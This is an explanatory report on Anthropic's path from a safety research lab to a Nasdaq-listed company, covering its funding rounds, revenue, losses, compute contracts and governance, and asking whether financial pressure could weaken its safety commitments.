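# Anthropic's growth from research lab to public company, and what it means for its safety commitments

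## What Anthropic set out to do and why its listing raises a question

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 to do research on AI safety. It now makes its money by selling access to Claude, a family of AI models that write, program and carry out tasks on a computer. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that the company ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion.

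Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus describing its business and risks. Most companies use it to warn about competition and regulation. Anthropic also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this worry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Lawyers write risk sections broadly to protect a company from lawsuits, so these sections are usually a poor guide to what the company believes. Anthropic's warning is easier to take at face value because its founders were publishing much the same one in 2023, when the company had no public investors.

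Anthropic's leaders think AI development might end in disaster, and they now answer, at least in part, to people who bought the company's shares hoping for a profit. The listing raises the question of whether Anthropic will keep its safety commitments when doing so costs those shareholders money.

### The break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early large language models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. He left with his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, and five colleagues. In short, they wanted a company that took safety more seriously, though Amodei's own account has more to do with trust. The Decoder reports that he led the GPT-3 project, but OpenAI's top leaders kept the key decisions on governance, safety studies and release strategy to themselves, and he stopped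 believing that they were sincere. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that he saw little point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust, according to Business Today (2026).

This is one side's account, and it comes from the head of a direct competitor. Still, it helps explain why the founders cared so much about corporate structure. If Amodei is right about OpenAI, talented people who worry about safety can build a company's most important model and have little influence over what happens to it, so it matters a great deal who leads the company. The same is true of Anthropic, and outsiders now have to decide how far to trust its leaders.

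Anthropic's founders chose to set up a business rather than a charity. The company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Its 2021 charter, as quoted by Willison (2026), gave that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions of the charter changed that phrase.

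### Why a safety laboratory would need revenue

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the plan. It starts from the founders' forecast that AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade or so if the computation used to train the largest models kept growing about tenfold a year. Several of the founders had worked on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. The founders also thought that nobody knew how to train a very powerful system to behave well reliably.

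The essay's central claim is that safety researchers need "frontier" models, the most capable ones in existence. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers may be unable to study them in small models. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers against a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how methods that work today change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from studying them.

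Training and running frontier models takes enormous amounts of compute (chips and data-centre capacity), which costs money. Anthropic explained why it wanted revenue when it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body that now elects a majority of its board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It wrote that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success greatly helps to pay for them. It also wanted a healthy business so that it could encourage a "race to the top", in which a serious competitor with high safety standards pushes others to match them. A company with no customers would have little such influence. The founders also want AI to be built for the good it could do if it goes well. In their letter to investors, they wrote that it could bring cures for major diseases within reach.

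The strongest part of this argument is the claim about frontier models, at least for dangers that emerge only at scale. The step from there to a large business is weaker, because the access safety researchers need could in principle come through a government laboratory or an agreement with another developer. The argument also sets no limit on how much money the company will need. Each generation of models costs more than the last, so a company that must stay at the frontier must keep raising more, and the stock market is one of the largest sources of money. On this view, the listing follows from the founding plan.

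Anthropic admitted early on that the plan could backfire. *Core views* describes a trade-off between speeding up dangerous technology and being so cautious that careful researchers study only outdated systems. The company trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. Anthropic also wrote in the essay that if AI safety turns out to be unsolvable, its job would be to warn people and help steer the world away from building dangerous systems. A listed company in that position would have to tell its shareholders that its main product should not be built.

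### The case against

Critics make two independent claims. One is that a safety-minded competitor speeds up the race by hiring researchers, buying chips and releasing models that rivals then feel they must beat. Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, that the essay never explained how the company's actions would affect other laboratories or why they would pay attention to its safety work.

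Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to The State of AI. Two months later, Huamani reports, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. That finding supports the charge that Anthropic is moving quickly, but it doesn't settle the central question in the dispute, which is whether the rest of the industry would be moving more slowly without Anthropic. The founders have always answered that powerful AI is probably coming anyway.

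Amodei responded to Coxon with an essay that called for an industry-wide slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would do the rest only if its competitors did too. There is a reasonable case for that position, since a company that slows down alone may lose its influence, but it makes the slowdown depend on rivals.

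The other claim is that money will change the company. Matuschak argued that founders, funders and employees would all face huge incentives to accelerate, and that anyone who expects them to resist needs to explain at length why they would. This can happen without bad faith, because people who benefit from a release can sincerely come to find the evidence for its safety persuasive. In February 2026, Amodei acknowledged that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*.

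Anthropic replies that what is good for safety is mostly good for revenue too. Ortutay (2026) observed in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company courts business customers by stressing how careful it is, and customers do have reasons to prefer a model that behaves predictably. But when it announced the Trust, Anthropic conceded that extreme cases might be different, and gave the example of evaluating a model for catastrophic risks when the company could be first to market. The disagreement is therefore only about a small number of expensive decisions, and a good record on ordinary days is weak evidence of how Anthropic would make them.

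### How shareholders put pressure on a company

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually carries a vote and a claim on whatever the company pays out to its owners. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and oversees major decisions. Directors have a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time, and investors can then trade them on an exchange.

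Anthropic had investors long before its IPO. By 2023 it had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, according to Fortune (2023). The listing adds a large and changing group of shareholders, most of whom have never spoken to the founders, and a public share price that changes throughout the trading day.

Under the usual rules, only shareholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them for breach of duty. Anthropic argued that these rules push boards to favour shareholders' financial interests, even if the law doesn't require it, and that the public has no similar power over directors even when a company's product could harm them. Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative, but its description of the usual arrangement is standard.

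Shareholders exert the most direct pressure through votes. Most large American companies now elect every director each year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders on matters such as strategy and executive pay, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A fund that thought a company was wasting money by holding back a finished model could campaign to replace the directors responsible. Shareholders can also sue. Judges seldom overrule an honest business decision, but directors who expect a lawsuit tend to choose the option easiest to defend in financial terms.

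Takeover bids work differently, because an outsider offers to buy the whole company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum.

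A falling share price puts pressure on a company even if nobody votes, sues or makes a takeover bid, because the company must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's stock because of its public benefit status. That would matter to Anthropic, which has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing and equipment, as Mills (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

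Employees who own stock also have a personal reason to want a higher share price. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Huamani reported that Dario Amodei's estimated fortune rose from just over $14 billion before the IPO to $22.7 billion that afternoon. He and the other founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the personal motive, but the promise is voluntary and a donor also has reason to want the gift to be worth more.

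Anthropic has blocked much of the pressure that comes through votes and takeovers. The Trust controls most board seats. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders also holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them. Neither arrangement keeps the share price from falling or protects employees' savings if it does.

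### What Anthropic may do, must do and is likely to do

At the opening bell, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. If the company had a finished model worth billions of dollars in sales and its safety researchers asked for six more months of testing, would the directors be allowed to agree, would they be required to, and would they do it?

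People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another. Supporters point to Anthropic's status as a PBC, which legally allows directors to accept the delay but doesn't require them to. Anthropic wrote that the PBC form does not make directors directly accountable to the public. Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and assume that the company won't wait if nobody can force it to. But people keep some promises that no court would enforce and break others. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that the real test would come if public benefit became costly.

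Corporate law, the charter and the distribution of votes help determine what Anthropic is allowed to do, and contracts and enforceable duties help determine what it is required to do. The useful evidence about what it is likely to do is how much financial pressure it faces, what it chose in the past when safety and revenue conflicted, and what happened to other companies that tried to protect a mission.

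## The financial record from 2021 to 2026

The cost to Anthropic of delaying a model depends on how it earns money and how much it has in reserve. Outsiders could only estimate these until the autumn of 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a June 2026 reconstruction of the company's finances, pointed out that nobody had published an audited figure for Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Most press reports relied on run-rate revenue, which scales revenue from a recent month or quarter up to a full year.

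When a company grows quickly, its run rate is far higher than the revenue in its accounts. Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, lists revenue of $80 billion for 2026, but that figure is Sacra's estimate of the run rate at the end of October.

| Year | Booked revenue | Run-rate revenue | Staff | Main products |
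| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Almost none | – | 7 founders at the start | None |
| 2022 | Almost none | – | About 40 (spring) | Claude, for internal research |
| 2023 | $41 million | $87 million (January 2024) | About 160 (July) | First public Claude, Claude 2 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $1 billion (year end) | About 950 (November) | Claude 3 and 3.5 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $9 billion (year end) | More than 2,000 (year end) | Claude Code, Claude 4 |
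| 2026 | $33.2 billion (nine months) | $80 billion (end of October) | – | Cowork, Opus 5.5, the Fable and Mythos models |

The run rates up to 2025 come from the investment firm InterCapital. The booked figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written analysis of the prospectus. That is a weak source, but the 2024 figure fits Reuters' report that revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025. The staff numbers come from press estimates and remarks by Dario Amodei, so they are approximate.

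In interviews, Amodei has said revenue grew about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and nearly $10 billion in 2025. These are year-end run rates. The accounts show almost the same growth, but each year's booked revenue was less than about half the figure he gave.

### The research years and the FTX stake

Anthropic relied on investors' money for its first two years. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the dangers of AI, led the first round in May 2021. Sacra lists Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other investors. Several of these backers were philanthropists interested in AI safety. Anthropic had no product, so it could hardly have promised them a quick return.

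The second round, in April 2022, was much larger, at $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led it, and his companies supplied about $500 million. He was then one of the biggest donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Amodei has since said that he had doubts about Bankman-Fried, and that he gave him non-voting shares and kept him off the board.

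FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing its customers' money. The managers of the bankrupt exchange now held about 8% of Anthropic and had to raise as much cash as they could for FTX's creditors. They sold the stake in two parts in 2024, for a little over $1.3 billion in all. The largest buyer belonged to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. If later funding rounds had diluted the holding by half, it would still have been worth about $70 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day on the stock market.

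A large block of Anthropic shares passed from a man who said he shared the company's mission to sellers who had no reason to care about it, and then to a foreign state's fund. Anthropic initiated none of these transfers. They did little harm because the shares carried no votes, but they showed the founders early on how quickly owners can change.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
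| May 2021 (Series A) | $124 million | Not announced | Jaan Tallinn |
| April 2022 (Series B) | $580 million | Not announced | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| May 2023 (Series C) | $450 million | About $4 billion | Spark Capital |
| Early 2024 (Series D) | $750 million | About $18 billion | Menlo Ventures |
| March 2025 (Series E) | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
| September 2025 (Series F) | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ |
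| February 2026 (Series G) | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue |
| May 2026 (Series H) | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia |

Amazon had also invested about $8 billion outside these rounds by early 2025, and Google about $3 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic raised about $125 billion in total before the listing, while Mowshowitz took a figure of $141 billion from the prospectus. By either figure, most of the money arrived in 2026. Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic still had $131 billion of it, so the company had used up little of what it raised.

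### From a chatbot to a coding business

Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It first offered the model mainly to companies that wanted to build it into their own software, and opened a chat website to consumers that July. By then OpenAI had most of the consumer market, which it still leads. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026.

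Selling to businesses suited a company with few users. A consumer on a $20 subscription pays the same each month however useful the model becomes, while a business usually pays for each token (a fragment of a few letters) that the model reads or writes, so its bill rises as it gives the model more work. Anthropic also didn't need a large sales force at first, because Amazon and Google sold Claude to their own cloud customers. Their platforms carried 11% of Anthropic's sales in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, Long Yue's Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting on a draft prospectus.

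Programming turned out to be the work businesses were most willing to pay AI to do. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent that takes an instruction such as "fix this bug", reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and presents the result for review. One task can involve dozens of calls to the model, so a programmer may use far more tokens than someone asking a chatbot questions. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of the company's growth and put the product's revenue run rate at more than $2.5 billion by February 2026.

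Anthropic gave its total run rate that month as $14 billion, so Claude Code accounted for a little under a fifth. Coding's total share was larger, because other companies' programming tools also run on Claude. According to the draft prospectus, two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. In *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported that some investors guessed they were the code editor Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the guess, but it is plausible, since both products offer Claude to programmers.

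Long reports that Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was more than $8 billion, about double the loss in 2024. This figure excludes interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. Anthropic spent nearly three dollars that year for every dollar customers paid it.

### Profit and loss in 2026

That changed within six months. The revenue and operating results in the table below come from the prospectus and its November amendment. Revenue for the last quarter of 2025 and the operating result for the first quarter of 2026 were calculated by subtraction from Anthropic's published totals.

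| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | – |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | – |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million |

These figures correct some earlier ones. Booked revenue in the first quarter was 2.3 times that of the quarter before, whereas InterCapital repeats a remark by Amodei to CNBC that the business grew "80-fold" in that quarter alone. He was probably giving an annual pace, since the run rate roughly tripled in those months, and tripling every quarter for a year would make it 81 times as large. For the second quarter, Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported in August, from documents for investors, that revenue had risen at least 14-fold in a year, which is consistent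 with the prospectus. For the third quarter, the amendment gave revenue of $16.96 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, compared with the $16.8 billion and 11% that Mowshowitz relayed from Bloomberg.

Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter of 2026 because revenue grew much faster than spending on compute, its largest expense. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned less than 70 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts that quarter's revenue at about $11.6 billion and its compute spending at about $5.6 billion.

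In the third quarter that ratio fell to $1.72. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and had taken a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' gifts to charity. The charge involved no cash in that quarter, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The compute spending is more informative than the charge because it shows that demand for Claude exceeded Anthropic's plans and was expensive to meet.

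There were signs of competition too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz thought several of Anthropic's models had disappointed customers and OpenAI's had impressed them. Growth over the three months was 47%, a third of the previous quarter's rate, though 47% would be extraordinary at almost any other company.

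### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, about three times its revenue, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its operations still brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the same months.

The difference comes mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon, among others, invested in Anthropic this way. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares that are worth $1 billion when the loan is made. If the share price rises fivefold, the note is worth $5 billion, because the investor can convert it into shares worth that much. Anthropic records these notes at their current value, so it would have to report the $4 billion increase as a loss, even though it hasn't paid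 anyone.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, which raised the value of the notes and increased the company's reported loss. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion first-half net loss to this kind of charge. In the third quarter, it accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss.

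The charge reflects a real loss to other shareholders, because noteholders who convert get shares cheaply and leave everyone else with a smaller part of the company. But Anthropic agreed to that when it issued the notes, and the charges stop once the holders convert. Mowshowitz argued that the notes were in effect already shares. The operating result and cash flow are much better guides than the net loss to whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

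### Who pays

In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions, according to Sacra. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) treats a similar split for the first half of the year as a split between businesses and individuals. This slightly understates businesses' share of revenue, because many of them buy subscriptions for their staff. InterCapital's estimate that businesses supply about 85% of revenue is probably more accurate.

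Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a fairly small group of customers. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier, and together they supplied 74% of revenue. Around 250 customers spent more than $10 million each. Roughly 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining 26%. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Much of the growth therefore came from existing customers using Claude more, and they could reduce their spending just as quickly.

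Most customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports, and Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who commit to a minimum. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in that quarter.

Anthropic has become slightly less dependent on its largest customers. No customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The top five supplied about a quarter, but their share fell to 21% in the third quarter. These customers have alternatives. Cursor has built its own model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a rival legal product.

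Anthropic's sales through cloud partners have caused a dispute over the size of its revenue. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the partner's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI told its investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to Long. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require this treatment because it sets the prices and provides the service. Reuters estimated the partners' cut for 2025 at $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales. Subtracting all of it would lower that year's revenue by less than 8%. OpenAI's "billions" could be right for the run rate in the spring of 2026, since the same share of $30 billion is about $2.3 billion, but that would still be a small part of Anthropic's revenue.

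Anthropic estimated that customers violating its usage policy or commercial terms accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. The company loses some of that revenue whenever it enforces its rules. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of revenue came from models no more than six months old. Customers switch to new models almost as soon as they appear, whether Anthropic or a competitor makes them. If Anthropic held back a finished model for six months of extra testing, most of its customers would by then be ready to replace the models it was still selling.

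### What a slowdown would cost

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which $447.5 billion is due before 2031. Its revenue has to grow to cover these commitments.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs excluding compute, share-based pay and charitable charges were about 27% of revenue. If that proportion held and revenue stopped growing at $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would take in $68 billion over a year and have about $50 billion left for compute. It has $70 billion in compute payments due in the 12 months from September 2026, so it would be about $20 billion short. It could cover that gap from its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments without raising more money.

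If revenue stayed flat from October 2026 to the end of 2030, Anthropic would have about $210 billion for compute, $237 billion less than it owes. The cash it held in September would run out around the middle of 2029 if the payments after the first year were evenly spread, and it would need another $105 billion to reach 2031. The $81 billion from the November share sale would cover most of that, assuming all of it went to the company.

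If revenue rose by even 3% a quarter, the need for capital beyond the September cash would fall from $105 billion to about $38 billion. At 10% a quarter, still far below the recent pace, revenue would cover all of Anthropic's spending over the period as a whole. These estimates exclude taxes and interest and assume that Anthropic signs no new contracts. The last assumption does the most to make Anthropic's finances look better than they are, because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier will certainly sign more.

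If customers left for newer models and revenue halved for a year, and Anthropic cut none of its other costs, it would fall about $54 billion short, which is well under half of its cash. It could therefore afford to delay a model by six months for safety reasons. If its directors refused a delay because they said the company would not survive it, these accounts would not support that claim. They would have a better case if they cited the share price or the risk of losing customers permanently. Anthropic could not afford a pause of several years unless its suppliers agreed to change their contracts or new investors paid for it.

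### When research stopped being the main activity

Azhar concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic "is no longer a lab". That seems accurate for 2026, but when the company changed depends on what one measures.

In 2024 customers covered about a tenth of Anthropic's operating costs, and investors covered the rest. The customers' share rose to a little over a third in 2025 and to 96% in the first nine months of 2026. By this measure, Anthropic depended mainly on investors until the end of 2025 and then quickly became almost self-supporting.

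Anthropic's staff numbers suggest that its shift toward commercial work began before Claude Code existed. The company grew from about 160 employees in mid-2023 to about 950 by November 2024. Publishing research doesn't require sixfold growth in 16 months, so much of that hiring must have been for building, selling and supporting products. Headcount is only a rough measure of the shift, though, because an engineer who makes training more efficient helps both the researchers and the sales team.

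Serving customers, however, took only a minority of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in those months, while computing and infrastructure for research and development cost $9.7 billion. The second figure can't be compute alone, because Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense for the period was only about $8.9 billion. It probably covers all research and development, including salaries. Even if the entire $2.4 billion went on compute, that was only about 27% of the $8.9 billion. Most of the rest presumably went on training new models and running experiments. The cost of serving customers also fell from nearly 90% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 15% a year later, which left far more of each sale to spend on the next model.

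Anthropic still used most of its compute for research when it went public, but what counted as research had changed. In 2022 the company trained a model and studied it without selling it. By 2026 a training run produced the model that would bring in most of the revenue six months later, and the accounts don't separate that work from safety research. According to Fortune (2026), by December 2025 Amodei thought Anthropic could overtake OpenAI as the largest AI company by revenue.

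The best single date for the change is 2025, when coding agents gave Anthropic a business large enough to pay for frontier models, as the founders had hoped. From then on, its research plans depended on customers continuing to buy. Products had already taken up much of the staff's time before 2025, though, and investors still covered most of the company's costs that year.

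## What investors and suppliers can require

Outside shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but suppliers can hold the company to its contracts with them, whoever sits on its board. By the time it listed, Anthropic had promised to spend roughly $895 billion, nearly all of it under those contracts.

### The size of the bill

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic raised its total compute commitments slightly, to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about eleven times its run-rate revenue at the end of October.

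The cash Anthropic held at the end of September would cover the first year's $70.7 billion in bills nearly twice over. The bills then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, well above what customers were paying in the autumn of 2026. Most of the remaining bills fall between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic can get out of some of these commitments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, about 24% of the total, comes from agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions. Many of the conditions concern the suppliers, who may still need financing, a site or a permit. Such conditions free Anthropic if the supplier can't deliver, but not if Anthropic simply wants less compute. Only $4.3 billion of the first year's payments come from these agreements. The total also excludes $150 billion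 to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed price.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts the contracts differently and classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's as non-cancellable. It lists no non-cancellable contracts for any other AI company, but that comparison is weak because most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are unpublished.

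Amodei explained in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. It loses customers to competitors if it buys too little, and may be unable to pay if it buys too much. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Even that scenario must involve a lot of growth, since Kahn reported that the company told investors "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

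Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, argued that workers, small investors and retirees would bear the losses when the company's bills came due. The same mismatch between fixed bills and customers who can leave also matters for safety, because it gives a company a standing reason to keep releasing models.

### What each partner supplies and which terms give it leverage

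Most of the money goes to a few companies that also invest in Anthropic, sell its models or compete with it. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) sets out these roles, based on the prospectus. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, gives the fullest account of the terms. Its figures agree with Rijo's where the two overlap. The table also includes changes from November.

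| Partner | What it supplies | Its investment | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | TPU chips and cloud capacity | Non-voting shares, with a 14.99% cap | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium chips and cloud capacity | Convertible notes and non-voting shares, with a 12% cap | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion to May 2033 |
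| Nvidia | Chips, through other companies' data centres | Up to $10 billion, agreed in November 2025 | Indirect, through cloud providers |
| Broadcom | Leased chips and equipment | Up to $42 billion in notes that could convert into shares | $161.2 billion of leases |
| SpaceX | Data centres with Nvidia chips | – | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments totaling about $276 billion, "regardless of actual usage". It can end each agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal if the capacity never arrives.

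Google's financing is the most directly tied to sales. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. By Zinner's account, Google has already paid $10 billion of what appears to be the same package. Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more until December 2030, but Google can defer the money if revenue over the previous twelve months falls short. Anthropic says it has always beaten the targets, which it blacked out in the published contract.

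The amount that depends on the targets may be smaller. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the IPO price, and any purchase would reduce the remaining funding by the same amount. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists Google among seven companies in a $26 billion private share sale planned alongside the IPO. If Google used its whole option there, only $10 billion would still depend on the targets. Even then, Google, whose Gemini model competes with Anthropic's, could withhold money from Anthropic when Anthropic's sales were weak.

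Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in further funding, in steps of $5 billion, as the two companies reach milestones for the compute Amazon provides. The deal they announced in April was for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Delaying a model wouldn't directly block this money, but slowing the expansion of data centres might.

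The 12% cap on Amazon's stake is a weak protection for Anthropic, because Amazon can waive it. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that it could not convert into shares without exceeding the cap. When those loans mature, Amazon can take repayment out of the money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have leverage as sales channels, since cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

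Nvidia has less contractual power, since Anthropic mostly gets its chips through cloud companies. But Rijo estimates that up to $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals rely on Nvidia's processors, so Nvidia could greatly affect Anthropic if chips were scarce and it had to choose which data centres to supply first.

Broadcom helps Google develop TPUs and leases equipment to Anthropic. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent, which would make it a lender too. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. A $10 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $15.6 billion at the lower rate and $19 billion at the higher one.

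The default terms could harm Anthropic more than the interest. The company warned that if it missed certain payments or obligations, much of its lease debt could come due at once and its ability to use the notes to pay that debt could be limited, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Anthropic also disclosed "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom's several roles.

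SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, a rival to Claude. Its first deal to supply Anthropic with compute, in May 2026, was for $1.25 billion a month, according to the business news site Verdict. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December. The initial terms end in January and March 2027, and after that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore leave SpaceX more easily than any other large supplier, but a competitor could also withdraw about $37 billion a year of compute with three months' warning.

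### Influence without votes

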